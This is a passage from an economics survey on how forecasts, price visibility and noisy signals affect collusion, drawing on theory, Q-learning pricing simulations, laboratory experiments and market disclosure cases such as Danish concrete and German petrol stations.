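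Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, puts numbers on the argument. Two sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make, and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Buyers take 10 − p units in a boom and 6 − p in a slump. Booms and slumps are equally likely in every period, and both sellers see which has arrived before they set prices. The monopoly price is 5 in a boom and 3 in a slump, which gives each seller 12.5 or 4.5, or 8.5 on average. A seller that slightly undercuts its rival in a boom takes the rival's 12.5 as well. If both then earn nothing for ever, the cut fails to pay when

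12.5 ≤ 8.5 × δ/(1 − δ)

which requires a δ of about 0.595. Less patient sellers have to lower the boom price until a cut is no longer worth it. At δ = 0.55 they can still charge 3 in a slump but only about 1.70 in a boom. Prices are countercyclical, meaning lower in booms than in slumps, for any δ between 0.5 and about 0.583. Green and Porter's price wars, by contrast, follow weak demand.

At δ = 0.55, sellers who could not see demand in advance would charge 4 in every period and expect to earn 8 each, while sellers who see demand earn only about 5.79. Without seeing demand, a seller would expect to gain 8 from a price cut whatever the state of the market, so a δ of 0.5 would be enough to deter it. Each seller sees the other's past prices perfectly in both cases, so detection does not explain the difference in earnings.

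### Q-learners that see demand

Ye put two Q-learning agents into this market. Each chose among 11 prices between 0 and 5. The state consisted of current demand, the previous period's demand and both agents' previous prices, for a total of 484 states. Ye ran 1,000 sessions for each discount factor, with the learning and exploration rates of the 2020 baseline.

At δ = 0.66, 60 percent of sessions ended in countercyclical prices. In those sessions the agents charged an average of 1.44 in slumps and 0.77 in booms, close to the competitive level of 0.5 on this price grid, and earned 33 percent of the best collusive profit. At δ = 0.96, 79 percent of sessions ended with higher prices in booms, averaging 3.13 against 2.14 in slumps, and the agents earned 72 percent of the best collusive profit.

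Ye calls this pattern qualitatively consistent with Rotemberg and Saloner, and the order does match their theory, but the thresholds differ. At δ = 0.66 the theory allows full monopoly prices in both states, whereas the agents' boom prices had nearly collapsed. Countercyclical prices were most common for δ between 0.57 and 0.70, mostly above the theoretical cutoff. The agents apparently reacted to booms as much less patient sellers would.

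Ye also changed what the agents remembered. When the agents could not remember past prices, countercyclical pricing at δ = 0.66 almost disappeared and they priced competitively, so the pattern depended on being able to react to a rival. At δ = 0.96, agents without this memory learned to charge more in booms about as often as before. They could not punish a rival, so higher prices in booms are not evidence of a punishment scheme. Even with full memory at δ = 0.96, the best one-time price cut was unprofitable in only about half of cases.

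With the previous period's demand removed from the state, the agents still saw that period's prices but could no longer tell whether a low price had been a response to a boom or an attempt to undercut. The share of sessions in which both agents charged one constant price rose from 3 to 42 percent at δ = 0.66, and from almost none to 28 percent at δ = 0.96. Past demand helps an agent interpret its rival's moves, even though it does not help predict future demand in this market.

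The same ambiguity explains the results when only one agent could see demand. At δ = 0.66, every session ended at the competitive price of 0.5 in both booms and slumps. According to Ye, the uninformed agent could not tell its rival's adjustments from undercutting, so it protected itself with a low price, which the informed agent matched. At δ = 0.96, the uninformed agent usually kept a constant price while its rival varied its own and earned 10.7 percent more.

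In an earlier version of the simulation, agents that saw current demand but did not remember past demand earned 1.4 percent less at δ = 0.96 and 6.9 percent less at δ = 0.76 than agents that saw no demand at all. The loss is in the direction that the deviation effect predicts, but it is small.

### Forecasts and visible prices

Most sellers know demand only through a forecast. Miklós-Thal and Tucker extended Rotemberg and Saloner's model to forecasts of varying quality in *Collusion by Algorithm* (2019). They found that a better forecast helps colluding firms tailor prices to demand but also makes a cut more tempting when the forecast is high. Ye's market shows how the two effects trade off. With δ = 0.55 and a forecast that both sellers see, the best collusion they can sustain is:

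| Forecast is right | Price when it predicts a boom | Price when it predicts a slump | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 70% | 4.40 | 3.60 | 8.08 |
| 90% | 2.16 | 3.20 | 6.58 |
| 100% | 1.70 | 3.00 | 5.79 |

A mediocre forecast helps the sellers slightly because the temptation to undercut each other is still too weak to break their collusion. With a good forecast, the temptation is so strong that they have to give up most of the extra profit from a boom to keep colluding.

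Miklós-Thal and Tucker conclude that better forecasting can lower prices and benefit consumers. In *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2024), they argue that fears about pricing algorithms may be overblown. But their result concerns software that predicts demand. A learning agent that discovers how to punish its rival poses a separate problem.

The result also assumes that each seller gets the forecast directly. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, study an intermediary, such as a shared pricing service, that observes demand and chooses what to tell the firms to maximise their collusive profit. Its best policy is "upper censorship", which means revealing demand when it is low and otherwise concealing exactly how high it is. Firms then can't identify the strongest booms, so they can't wait for those booms to cut prices. Prices become rigid and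 exceed the monopoly level in some demand states. In the example above, an intermediary with a perfect forecast could raise each seller's profit from 5.79 to 8 by withholding it.

### Forecasts and hidden prices

When sellers cannot see each other's prices, a forecast also helps them detect cheating. *Reduced Demand Uncertainty and the Sustainability of Collusion* (O'Connor and Wilson, 2019) starts from a price-setting version of Green and Porter's model with two independent shocks. Each shock reduces demand, and if both occur, nobody buys. A seller that makes no sales therefore cannot tell whether both shocks have occurred or its rival has undercut it.

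Suppose each of the two shocks has an independent 20 percent chance of striking, and that without cheating, a firm's sales fall to zero only when both strike, which happens in 4 percent of periods. If forecasting software predicts one shock perfectly, zero sales in a period without that shock prove that the rival cheated, and firms can punish it permanently without risking a false alarm. When the predicted shock does strike, zero sales may not be the result of cheating, because the other shock still strikes 20 percent of the time.

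A would-be cheater can also use the software to predict when the market is likely to be strong. O'Connor and Wilson find that the software can either enable collusion or prevent it. In their numerical examples with linear demand, consumers gain most when the software removes much of the uncertainty and δ is low. If the firms collude at the monopoly price both before and after adopting the software, they gain and consumers lose.

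Martin and Rasch (2024), in *Demand forecasting, signal precision, and collusion with hidden actions*, vary the quality of the forecast continuously. In the working-paper version, the market is equally likely to have customers or none, and two firms see the same forecast of whether it will have any. Some customers are loyal. The rest can be won with a slightly lower price and a costly promotion. Suppose a promotion costs 0.15 and would attract extra customers worth 0.25. After a favourable forecast that is right 60 percent of the time, promoting breaks even, and with a perfect forecast it earns 0.10. Martin and Rasch call this increase in the gain from promoting the poaching effect. It competes with a monitoring effect, which is that better forecasts reduce false alarms.

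The poaching effect dominates while forecasts are poor, and the monitoring effect dominates once they are good. Collusive profit therefore falls and then rises as forecasts improve, and with perfect forecasts it equals the profit of firms that see each other's actions. These firms profit least from collusion at intermediate accuracy, whereas Sugaya and Wolitzky's two territorial firms collude most easily at intermediate precision. Moderately informed sellers are therefore not always the ones that collude most easily.

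### Signals about customers

Peiseler, Rasch and Shekhar (2022), in *Imperfect information, algorithmic price discrimination, and collusion*, model sellers of differentiated products who receive private, noisy signals of customers' preferences and can charge different customers different prices. When signals are poor, more precision makes collusion easier to sustain, but past a threshold it makes collusion harder. One reason is that a firm that knows which customers prefer its rival can offer discounts to them alone, without reducing its margin on its own customers.

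Peiseler and colleagues find that banning price discrimination can help prevent collusion as long as signals are sufficiently noisy. The case for a ban would weaken as customer data improve, because very precise signals already make collusion harder.

### When the deviation effect dominates

The deviation effect is strongest when firms would detect cheating anyway and conditions vary enough to make some moments much better for cheating than others. Territorial cartels meet both requirements, as do sellers who have visible prices and can forecast booms. If conditions are steady and actions are hard to see, better information mostly improves monitoring, as Stigler expected. Sugaya and Wolitzky constructed a steady market in which letting firms see prices breaks a division of territory, but their proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, far lower than is realistic for firms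 that reprice often. They also report that full transparency is best for sustaining cooperation when firms with linear demand compete in quantities, or in prices with differentiated products.

Patience matters as much as the type of information. In Ye's market, two sellers with a discount factor δ above 0.595 gain from a perfect forecast, because they can charge the monopoly price in each state and earn 8.5 instead of 8. With ten sellers the threshold rises to about 0.93, since each has more to gain from taking the whole market, but a shop that reprices daily would still have a δ above that. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect better forecasts to break up collusion among patient sellers who see each other's prices. Better forecasts are more likely to do so where rivals take a long time to discover a price cut.

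Ye's simulation tests only one of these results, the one about observed booms, and only with demand fully visible or hidden. The models of territorial cartels, hidden prices and customer signals assume that firms can calculate the best moment to cheat. A Q-learner would have to find that moment by exploring, and every additional input gives it more states to learn about. Its designer can also leave rivals' sales out of the state, which a cartel member cannot do. The agent then cannot use those sales to time its price cuts, although a designer who expects to profit from well-timed cuts has a reason to include the sales data.

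## Evidence from laboratory subjects and real markets

Unlike the firms in the equilibrium models, people in a laboratory mostly learn what works by playing, as learning agents do. Experimenters can also control what each player sees, whereas in a real market a change in what sellers can see of one another usually also changes what buyers can see.

### One dilemma, three kinds of monitoring

In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette had 206 subjects play a repeated social dilemma in pairs. Each player earned 42.2 points per round on average when both cooperated and 19.8 when both defected. When only one defected, the defector earned 50.2 and the cooperator 11.8. After each round the game continued with probability 0.9, which works like a discount factor of 0.9.

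One group saw their partners' moves exactly. The other two saw a signal of their partner's move that was wrong 10 percent of the time. In the public monitoring group, each player also saw the signal their partner had received, while players in the private monitoring group saw only their own. All three groups faced the same random variation in payoffs, so only the signals differed.

In the 2015 version of the paper, subjects in their last four games cooperated in 46 percent of rounds under both perfect and private monitoring, and in 58 percent under public monitoring. The rate under public monitoring was significantly higher than under perfect monitoring, while the rate under private monitoring did not differ significantly from either. A moderately noisy signal thus did not reduce cooperation. This is compatible with Kandori's theorem, which does not predict which sustainable outcome players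 will choose.

Subjects limited the damage from false alarms by changing their strategies. If two players under public monitoring had both defected forever after the first bad signal, they would have kept only 37 percent of the gain from cooperation, but few did so. The researchers estimated which strategies best explained each group's choices and classed a strategy as lenient if a single bad signal did not always trigger punishment. Lenient strategies made up 33 percent of the total under perfect monitoring, 48 percent under public monitoring and 51 percent under private monitoring, although the difference between perfect and private was not statistically significant.

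Under private monitoring, about a fifth of subjects appeared to keep a running score, adding a point for each good signal and subtracting one for each bad signal, and to defect only while the score was negative. Another tenth waited for three bad signals in a row and then defected permanently. Both rules fit the argument that a seller should attribute a single bad month to luck, and both are far simpler than the finely balanced randomising in the theory of private monitoring. Subjects did learn to punish, however. In the first game they cooperated about 25 percentage points more often after a good signal than after a bad one, and by the last game the difference under private monitoring was 54 points.

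Noise does reduce cooperation in other designs. In *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) showed the two players a single number that depended on chance and on both players' moves. Cooperation fell steadily as they added noise. Like the market price in Green and Porter's model, this signal could not identify which player had defected. In the three-way comparison, each player generated a separate signal, which may be why noise did less harm there. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* reviews an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama (2013) that varied the accuracy of private signals. Subjects cooperated more when signals were more accurate, and also reacted more strongly to them.

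*Private Monitoring Revisited* compared several sets of payoffs and found that public signals produced more cooperation than private ones only when cooperating cost a player a lot relative to what it gave the partner. In the game that Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette used, cooperating gave the partner 3.8 times what it cost, so subjects had good reason to overlook a bad signal even without a shared history.

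### Errors in carrying out a move

Chance can also change the move itself. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. Players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so they couldn't be sure that their partner's move was intended. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8.

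Where cooperation gave the partner four times what it cost, the results in the last four games were:

| Chance that a move was reversed | Cooperation, all rounds | Still cooperated after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Rare errors made people more tolerant and left cooperation about as high as before. At the higher error rate, tolerance was no longer enough to sustain that level of cooperation. Even when both players meant to cooperate, at least one move went wrong in 23 percent of rounds, and more subjects defected throughout. Many told the researchers that they had attributed a partner's first defection to error.

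A partner can exploit leniency. One common strategy, which punished a partner only after two defections in a row, earned less than it might have against somebody who alternated between defecting and cooperating. But few subjects exploited it, and lenient strategies were among the most successful in the games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. When cooperation gave the partner only 1.5 times what it cost, and permanent defection was the only equilibrium, cooperation fell to 32 percent. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

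*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* cites two experiments that help to separate the effect of errors from the effect of players' uncertainty about them. Rand and colleagues (2015) also made moves go wrong but showed each player what the partner had intended, and cooperation was similar to the level under perfect monitoring. Feinberg and Snyder (2002) occasionally altered subjects' payoffs in a repeated dilemma. Subjects colluded less when the experimenters kept these alterations secret than when they revealed them afterwards. The shocks were the same kind in both conditions, so the loss of cooperation came from signal noise, because a player who wasn't told about a shock could mistake bad luck for a partner's defection.

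### When good choices pay badly by chance

Payoff noise can hinder cooperation even when players see every move. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) paid one group of subjects fixed amounts: 10.5 cents each for mutual cooperation, 7.5 cents each for mutual defection, 17.5 cents for defecting against a cooperator, and half a cent for cooperating with a defector. Another group received lottery tickets with the same average values, so mutual cooperation gave each player a 10.5 percent chance of winning a dollar. Pairs played for ten periods and then changed partners, 20 times in all.

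With fixed payoffs, the share of subjects who cooperated in the first period of a game rose from 61 percent in the first game to 93 percent in the last. With lotteries, it rose only from 40 to 48 percent, an insignificant change. The lottery group started lower, but the gap remained among sessions that had started at the same level. Subjects could see their partner's move on the screen, so losing the lottery gave them no information about the partner. Yet after a period in which both had cooperated, subjects who had won the lottery cooperated again 83 percent of the time, while those who had lost did so 68 percent of the time.

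The lotteries also gave subjects more information to react to, so in a control treatment subjects received fixed payments but saw the results of irrelevant lotteries. First-period cooperation in the control rose from 61 to 92 percent, almost exactly as it had without the lotteries. The variation in players' own rewards, rather than the extra information, therefore held back cooperation.

Other subjects changed partners after every period, which removes the reason to cooperate. Here payoff noise had the opposite effect. Cooperation fell to about 10 percent within 20 periods with fixed payments but took 180 periods to fall that far with lotteries. If noise had only made cooperation less attractive, cooperation would have fallen faster with lotteries. Noise slowed learning in both settings, and its effect on cooperation depended on whether subjects were learning to cooperate or to defect. Learning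 agents in a market with noisy profits could therefore fail to discover collusion, or take a long time to discover that undercutting is profitable.

The size of the noise matters. In this experiment, the payoff from one period of mutual cooperation had a standard deviation of about 31 cents, ten times the 3-cent difference in average value between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The noise was much milder in the comparison of monitoring structures, where the corresponding difference was twice the standard deviation, and subjects still cooperated.

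### Copying the most profitable rival

Oligopoly experiments come closer to a real market because subjects choose outputs or prices. They can also let sellers see how much each rival earns, a kind of monitoring that theorists of collusion have said little about. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) found that some subjects copied successful rivals when they had the information to do so, which made markets more competitive.

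Copying has this effect because the biggest producer earns the most whenever the price is above cost. In Calzolari and colleagues' Cournot duopoly, where the price is 300 minus total output, suppose each firm initially produces 100 units and earns 10,000. If firm B raises its output to 120, the price falls to 80. B now earns 9,600, less than before, but A earns only 8,000. A sees that B is earning more and copies it, and both end up earning 7,200. The next firm to try a larger output will again earn more than its rival, so copying continues until the price falls to cost. The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that firms making identical goods end up at this price if they copy the best performer and occasionally make mistakes.

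Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, tested the idea on 96 subjects in markets with four firms selling similar goods. All subjects knew demand and costs, had a calculator for working out their best response, and played for 40 periods. Half saw only their rivals' average output or price. The others also saw what each rival had chosen and earned. The average prices in the last 20 periods were:

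| Firms choose | One-shot Nash price | Price with averages only | Price with each rival's choices and profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 76.5 | 76.30 | 52.17 |
| Prices | 39.3 | 45.23 | 41.33 |

The joint-monopoly price was 151 in both markets, and actual prices came nowhere near it. When firms chose outputs, the extra information lowered the price by about a third, and every group that had it produced more than any group that did not. When firms chose prices, the information had no significant effect. The authors found this contrast puzzling, but there was less room for an effect in the price-setting markets. Copying the best performer would lead to a price of 31.8 in either case, which is only 7.5 below the Nash price when firms choose prices but almost 45 below it when they choose outputs.

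In these markets, subjects who saw individual profits also saw individual choices. Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, separated the two in markets with three firms. When subjects saw only total output, markets tended towards the Cournot outcome. Seeing each rival's output but not its profit favoured collusion, because subjects could follow a firm that set a cooperative example. Seeing profits as well made it easier to copy the firm that earned most, and pushed more markets towards the competitive outcome. Sellers who see only each other's prices or outputs can still detect when a rival undercuts them, but they are less likely to notice that the rival now earns more than they do.

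The effect of profit information can also fade over time. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013), 72 subjects played 1,200 periods of four seconds each, changing rivals every 400 periods. They saw every rival's output and profit but did not know the demand function. In duopolies, the median price rose from 13.98 in the first 50 periods, below the Nash price of 20, to 107.36 in the last 400. The median profit gain rose from about −56 percent to 98 percent. Three-firm markets also became less competitive, but their profit gain was only about 13 percent by the end.

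The subjects had stopped copying the most profitable rival and had begun to match the average output of the others. They also tended to continue any change in output that had raised their profit and to reverse one that had lowered it. Matching punishes a rival for expanding, because the others soon expand too. The punishment ends once the rival cuts back. Subjects reached high prices this way without learning their best response to a rival's output. The experiment shows that profit information need not prevent collusion, and that 40 periods can be too few for collusion to appear. It doesn't show that the information caused the later collusion, because Friedman and colleagues had no comparison group that could not see profits.

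A standard Q-learning agent has no mechanism for copying a rival. Information about its rivals' earnings would affect its prices only if a designer included it in the agent's state or reward.

### Markets where prices became public

Records of real cartels suggest that their members valued information about one another. A review by Levenstein and Suslow (2006), cited in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that trade associations and joint sales agencies helped cartels by collecting and circulating data. But such records mostly concern cartels that the authorities caught, and provide little evidence about firms that failed to collude because they lacked information. Changes in disclosure rules allow a better test.

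Denmark provides the clearest case of disclosure that raised prices. Buyers of ready-mixed concrete used to negotiate confidential discounts, so a supplier could undercut its rivals without their knowing by how much. In October 1993 the Danish competition authority began to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged, hoping to increase competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, and concluded that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise.

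The timing and size of the increase fit Stigler's account of secret discounts. Publication may also have raised prices by making suppliers reluctant to give one builder a discount that every other builder could read about and ask for. This effect would not require any threat of retaliation from rivals, and the price data alone do not separate the two explanations.

Petrol stations already display their prices, so disclosure changes less for them. In 2012 Chile began requiring stations to post their prices on a government website, phasing in the rule by area. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, compared areas before and after the rule took effect and found that retail margins rose by roughly a tenth on average. The increase was larger where consumers made little use of the website. Stations could now check all their competitors' prices online, while many drivers kept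 buying from their usual stations.

From 2015, large supermarket chains in Israel had to post the price of every item in every shop online. Ater and Rigbi, in *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising*, found that this disclosure lowered prices by 4 to 5 percent compared with several control groups. Few shoppers studied the raw data, but journalists used it to compare chains, and cheaper chains quoted the comparisons in their advertising. Shoppers could use these comparisons, so expensive chains risked losing customers.

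A small model shows how the two uses of price data differ. Suppose two sellers serve 100 customers who will each pay up to 1 for a product that costs nothing to supply. A share λ of the customers compare prices, and the rest are loyal and split evenly. If both sellers charge 1, each earns 50. A seller that undercuts slightly wins all the customers who compare, and gains 50λ. If the sellers compete instead, each earns on average only what its loyal customers would pay, 50(1 − λ), so the end of collusion costs each of them 50λ per period. With ρ again the probability that a rival detects a cut and no false alarms, collusion holds if

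50λ ≤ ρ × δ × 50λ/(1 − δ)

The λ cancels, which leaves δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ). If disclosure raises ρ from 0.1 to 1, the patience δ that sellers need falls from 0.91 to 0.5. If disclosure instead raises the share of customers who compare prices from 20 to 60 percent, competing sellers earn 20 instead of 40, but collusion is no less stable, because the temptation to cheat and the punishment for it grow in the same proportion.

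Real markets will not balance so exactly. But the model suggests that well-informed buyers lower prices mainly where sellers still compete, and that better-informed sellers raise prices mainly where a lack of information had prevented collusion. Danish concrete sellers had been unable to see one another's discounts, so disclosure gave them a great deal of new information. Israeli chains could already check one another's shelves, though checking thousands of items took time, and the new comparisons gave shoppers more information than they had before.

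Germany shows how hard it can be to tell which effect is larger. Since 2013, petrol stations there have had to report every price change to a government unit within minutes, and drivers can look up the prices on their phones. *The Impact of the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels on Gasoline Prices in Germany* (Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth, 2017) compared Germany with other European countries and found that prices rose. *Price Transparency Against Market Power* (Montag and Winter, 2020) compared German stations with French ones and found that margins fell, especially where local radio reported fuel prices. The estimated average effect therefore depends on the comparison group. The radio result supports the view that disclosure helps buyers when somebody draws their attention to it.

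### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Automatic pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the same German data to study what happened to the margins of stations that adopted it. No public record shows which stations did, so they looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly, for instance because they began to change prices more often or respond faster to rivals, and treated such a break as adoption.

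Stations choose whether to adopt the software, and those that expect higher margins may be more willing to pay for it, which would make it look more profitable than it is. To deal with this, the study used adoption across a station's brand to predict the station's own adoption, on the reasoning that a decision at the brand's headquarters has little to do with conditions at one site.

In the 2020 working-paper version, stations without local competitors did not raise their margins when they adopted the software. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28 percent if both did. This pattern counts against the idea that the software merely estimated demand better, since a local monopolist would have profited from that too. The increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted, which is consistent with algorithms that needed time to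 learn.

But other explanations remain. Software that matches a rival's price cut within minutes makes cutting pointless, whether it learned to do so or a programmer wrote the rule. The study had data on prices but not on the code. It also could not test how one station reacts when the other is forced to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did with their simulated agents. The 28 percent is an estimate for markets where both stations appeared to adopt the software. If the method misclassified some stations, the effect of actual adoption may differ.

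The study provides limited evidence about monitoring, because every station could see its rivals' prices almost in real time both before and after it adopted the software. Stations probably made more use of this data after adoption, since software, unlike a station manager, can check every rival continuously. The results are therefore consistent with high prices that depend on close observation of rivals, but they don't show how much margins would have fallen if stations had been unable to see one another's prices. Measuring that would require comparing similar markets with the same software but different disclosure rules.

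## Pricing agents that see only a noisy market price

In a simulation, researchers can keep pricing software the same and change only what it observes, which they could not do with the records of German petrol stations. Calzolari and colleagues did this in the Cournot duopoly described earlier, where the price is on average 300 minus total output. Each firm produces 100 units in the one-shot equilibrium and 75 if the two split the monopoly output.

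### Which prices give a rival away

As in Green and Porter's model, demand varies at random and the firms see only the price. The price is 290 minus total output when demand is low and 310 minus total output when it is high, and the two states are equally likely in every period. Two Q-learners each choose among 15 outputs, from 70 to 105 in steps of 2.5, before they know the state of demand. Each then remembers only the resulting price. There are 37 possible prices, so an agent must learn 555 estimates, compared with 3,375 if it remembered both outputs. The discount factor of 0.95, the learning and exploration rates and the stopping rule match the 2020 baseline.

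Suppose that firm A has produced 80 units and wants to infer firm B's output from the market price. If the price is above 140, demand must have been high, because low demand would have led to a lower price even at B's smallest output. If the price is below 125, demand must have been low. In both cases, A can calculate B's output exactly. But each price from 125 to 140 is consistent with two combinations of demand and output. A price of 130, for example, could mean that B produced 80 units in a low-demand period or 100 in a high-demand one. Seven of the 23 prices that A might see, or 30 percent, are ambiguous.

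B can therefore hide extra output only when demand is high. If B produces 95 units when demand is high, A sees a price of 135, the same price as if B had produced 75 when demand was low. If B produces 95 when demand is low, the price drops to 115, so A knows that B overproduced.

The Q-learners cannot make full use of this logic because their state includes neither their own previous output nor the rival's. An agent responds to a price of 130 in the same way no matter how much it had produced.

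### A price war that ends by itself

The agents reached a profit gain of 76.25 percent. If both produced the same amount in every period, a gain of that size would mean that each produced about 87 units and the price averaged about 126, roughly halfway between the competitive price of 100 and the monopoly price of 150.

A firm in Green and Porter's model fights a price war for a fixed number of periods and then goes back to restricting output, so it has to remember when the war began. An agent that remembers only one price can't do this. If it and its rival both produced 100 units after every low price, the next price would be about 100, which is also low, so the war would never end.

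The Q-learners did not need to remember when a price war had started, because the strength of the punishment served the same purpose. On average over 1,000 sessions, they punished a low price by producing more, but not enough to keep the price that low. The price therefore recovered a little, the next response was milder, and the price war gradually ended.

A simple rule shows how this works. Let both firms produce

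q = 80 + k(140 − p)

where p is the previous price and k sets how strongly they react. With demand at its average of 300, the price rests at 140. If it falls short of 140 by some amount, the next shortfall is 2k times as large, so the war fades only if k is below 0.5. Suppose k is 0.4 and one firm produces 105 units for a single period. The price falls to 115 and then climbs to 120, 124 and 127.2. The firm gains 875 at once and loses about 1,280 in discounted later profit, so the move does not pay. With k at 0.25 the price recovers faster, but the later loss is only about 320 and overproducing pays. A punishment of this kind has to be weak enough to die out and strong enough to hurt.

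Calzolari and colleagues checked the pattern by forcing one agent to overproduce for a period while holding demand either high or low. The rival raised its output, and both agents then gradually returned to their earlier behaviour. The response was weaker when demand was high, because the effect of extra output on the price can then be mistaken for a fall in demand.

A fall in demand triggers the same punishment as cheating, because the agents see only that the price is low. Agents therefore regularly punish each other when none has cheated. The firms in Green and Porter's model do this too, because otherwise a firm could cheat and blame weak demand, but these agents had to learn it by trial and error.

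However, the smooth curve of output against price is an average across sessions. Individual pairs ended up with very different strategies, depending on what they happened to try while exploring, so the curve may not fit any single agent.

### Separating signal noise from payoff noise

Demand shocks make profits noisier as well as hiding the rival's output. To separate the two effects, the researchers also ran the market with constant demand and with agents that remembered both outputs. The profit gains were:

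| What each agent remembers | Constant demand | Demand of 290 or 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Both outputs | 84.16% | 79.72% |
| Only the price | 89.60% | 76.25% |

Agents that saw both outputs lost 4.44 points because of the shocks. They knew exactly what their rival had done, so the loss came from payoff noise. Agents that saw only the price lost 13.35 points, because the shocks also made the price a less reliable guide to their rival's output. The difference of 8.91 points is the paper's estimate of the monitoring effect. It assumes that payoff noise harms both kinds of agent equally, which is uncertain because they have different numbers of estimates to learn.

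With constant demand, hiding the outputs raised profits. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that agents with fewer estimates to learn get more experience of each one, and that simpler strategies may be easier to coordinate. A regulator who hid rivals' outputs would cause both this effect and the loss of monitoring. In the market with shocks, the agents that saw only the price did just 3.5 points worse than those that saw everything, which is the more relevant number for a policy of hiding data.

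The shocks in this market are small, so the researchers also tried five equally likely demand levels from 250 to 350 and let the agents choose among 27 outputs from 60 to 125. By the same reasoning as before, about 70 percent of prices are then ambiguous. The profit gain was 71.93 percent for agents that saw only the price and 84.42 percent for agents that saw both outputs. The average strategy also changed, with output hardly responding to moderate changes in price and rising only after large falls. Similarly, in the theory of optimal cartels, firms reserve punishment for the prices that most strongly suggest cheating.

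The paper puts the monitoring effect in this noisier market at about 17 points, but its figures give (89.60 − 71.93) − (84.16 − 84.42) = 17.93, which is closer to 18. A more serious problem is that the constant-demand figures of 89.60 and 84.16 are identical to those in the first comparison, although the agents now had 27 outputs to choose from instead of 15. New simulations would almost certainly have given different results, because an agent that remembers both outputs has 19,683 estimates to learn on the larger grid, and the paper reports that the larger grid alone raised the price-only gain from 76 to about 80 percent. The November 2020 draft by Calzolari and colleagues contains the same repeated figures. The researchers most likely carried the old results over.

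Comparisons within the larger grid avoid the problem. With large shocks, agents that saw only the price did 12.5 points worse than agents that saw both outputs. The price-only agents' gain fell from about 80 percent with small shocks to 72 percent with large ones. More signal noise reduced collusion, but the agents kept most of their extra profit even when demand swung by a third of its average.

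### More firms, longer memory and new partners

The profit gain in the noisy market was 72.7 percent with three firms and 66.6 percent with four. In the 2020 price-setting market, where agents saw every rival's price, it was 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. The markets differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap may arise partly because an agent that watches only the market price has one number to remember, however many rivals it faces.

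Longer memory did not help. Agents that remembered two prices reached 75.7 percent, about the same as agents that remembered one, and agents that remembered three reached only 64.5 percent. In principle, a longer memory allows better strategies, including price wars of fixed length. But an agent that remembers three prices has 50,653 possible states and must learn about 760,000 estimates, which the authors suspect is too many to learn well.

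The profit gain rose to 86.7 percent when demand had a correlation of 0.9 from one period to the next. Demand then changes in about one period in twenty instead of one in two, so a sudden fall in the price is less likely to be a false alarm. This probably explains the increase, though the paper does not test it.

The researchers also gave trained agents new partners and switched exploration off. The profit gain fell from 75 to about 40 percent, rose back above 60 percent within a few thousand periods, and approached its new long-run level in 5 to 10 percent of the original training time. The same change of partners in the 2020 market cut the gain from 85 to about 20 percent. A rule such as "produce more when the price is low" may transfer to new partners better than a separate response to each of 225 pairs of prices.

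*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* similarly reports that Q-learners in its Cournot simulations colluded less when they saw a noisy version of their rivals' outputs than when they saw the exact outputs, but they still colluded.

### Whether the punishments deter anyone

The evidence that these price wars deter cheating is weaker than the evidence that they occur. Calzolari and colleagues do not report how often forced overproduction cost the agent money, or what impatient agents would do in this market. Researchers have examined learned punishments much more closely in price-setting markets with perfect monitoring, but they disagree about what they found.

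Calvano and colleagues (2023) treat it as a sign of genuine collusion when agents' prices depend on their patience. Two sellers offered an identical product that cost 1 to supply and for which buyers would pay up to 2. Agents that explored at random and remembered the last prices charged competitive prices when their discount factor was low, and charged more only as it rose. Agents that started with inflated estimates charged high prices even with a discount factor near zero, when the threat of future punishment could not have influenced them. These agents also did not punish forced price cuts.

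The 2020 study by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues also supports this view. Across the learning and exploration rates they tried, the harshness of the punishment had a correlation of 0.76 with the profit gain. On the path the agents actually followed, about half of the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, and the average agent gave up only 0.2 percent of the profit it could have earned.

In their October 2026 audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept these statistics but dispute the interpretation. They read the earlier measure as covering a single price change, after which the agent returns to its learned strategy. The 17.5 percent gain they computed comes from plans that keep departing from that strategy, in situations the pair rarely meets during training.

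They also tested whether the return to high prices after a cut is evidence of a punishment scheme. When they filled the agents' tables with random numbers, prices still returned to their earlier level in 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for trained pairs. The return took about 14 periods for random pairs and about 5 for trained ones. A return by itself is therefore weak evidence of punishment. The same tables could have held rules that punish a cut and then forgive it, as the researchers showed by writing such rules by hand.

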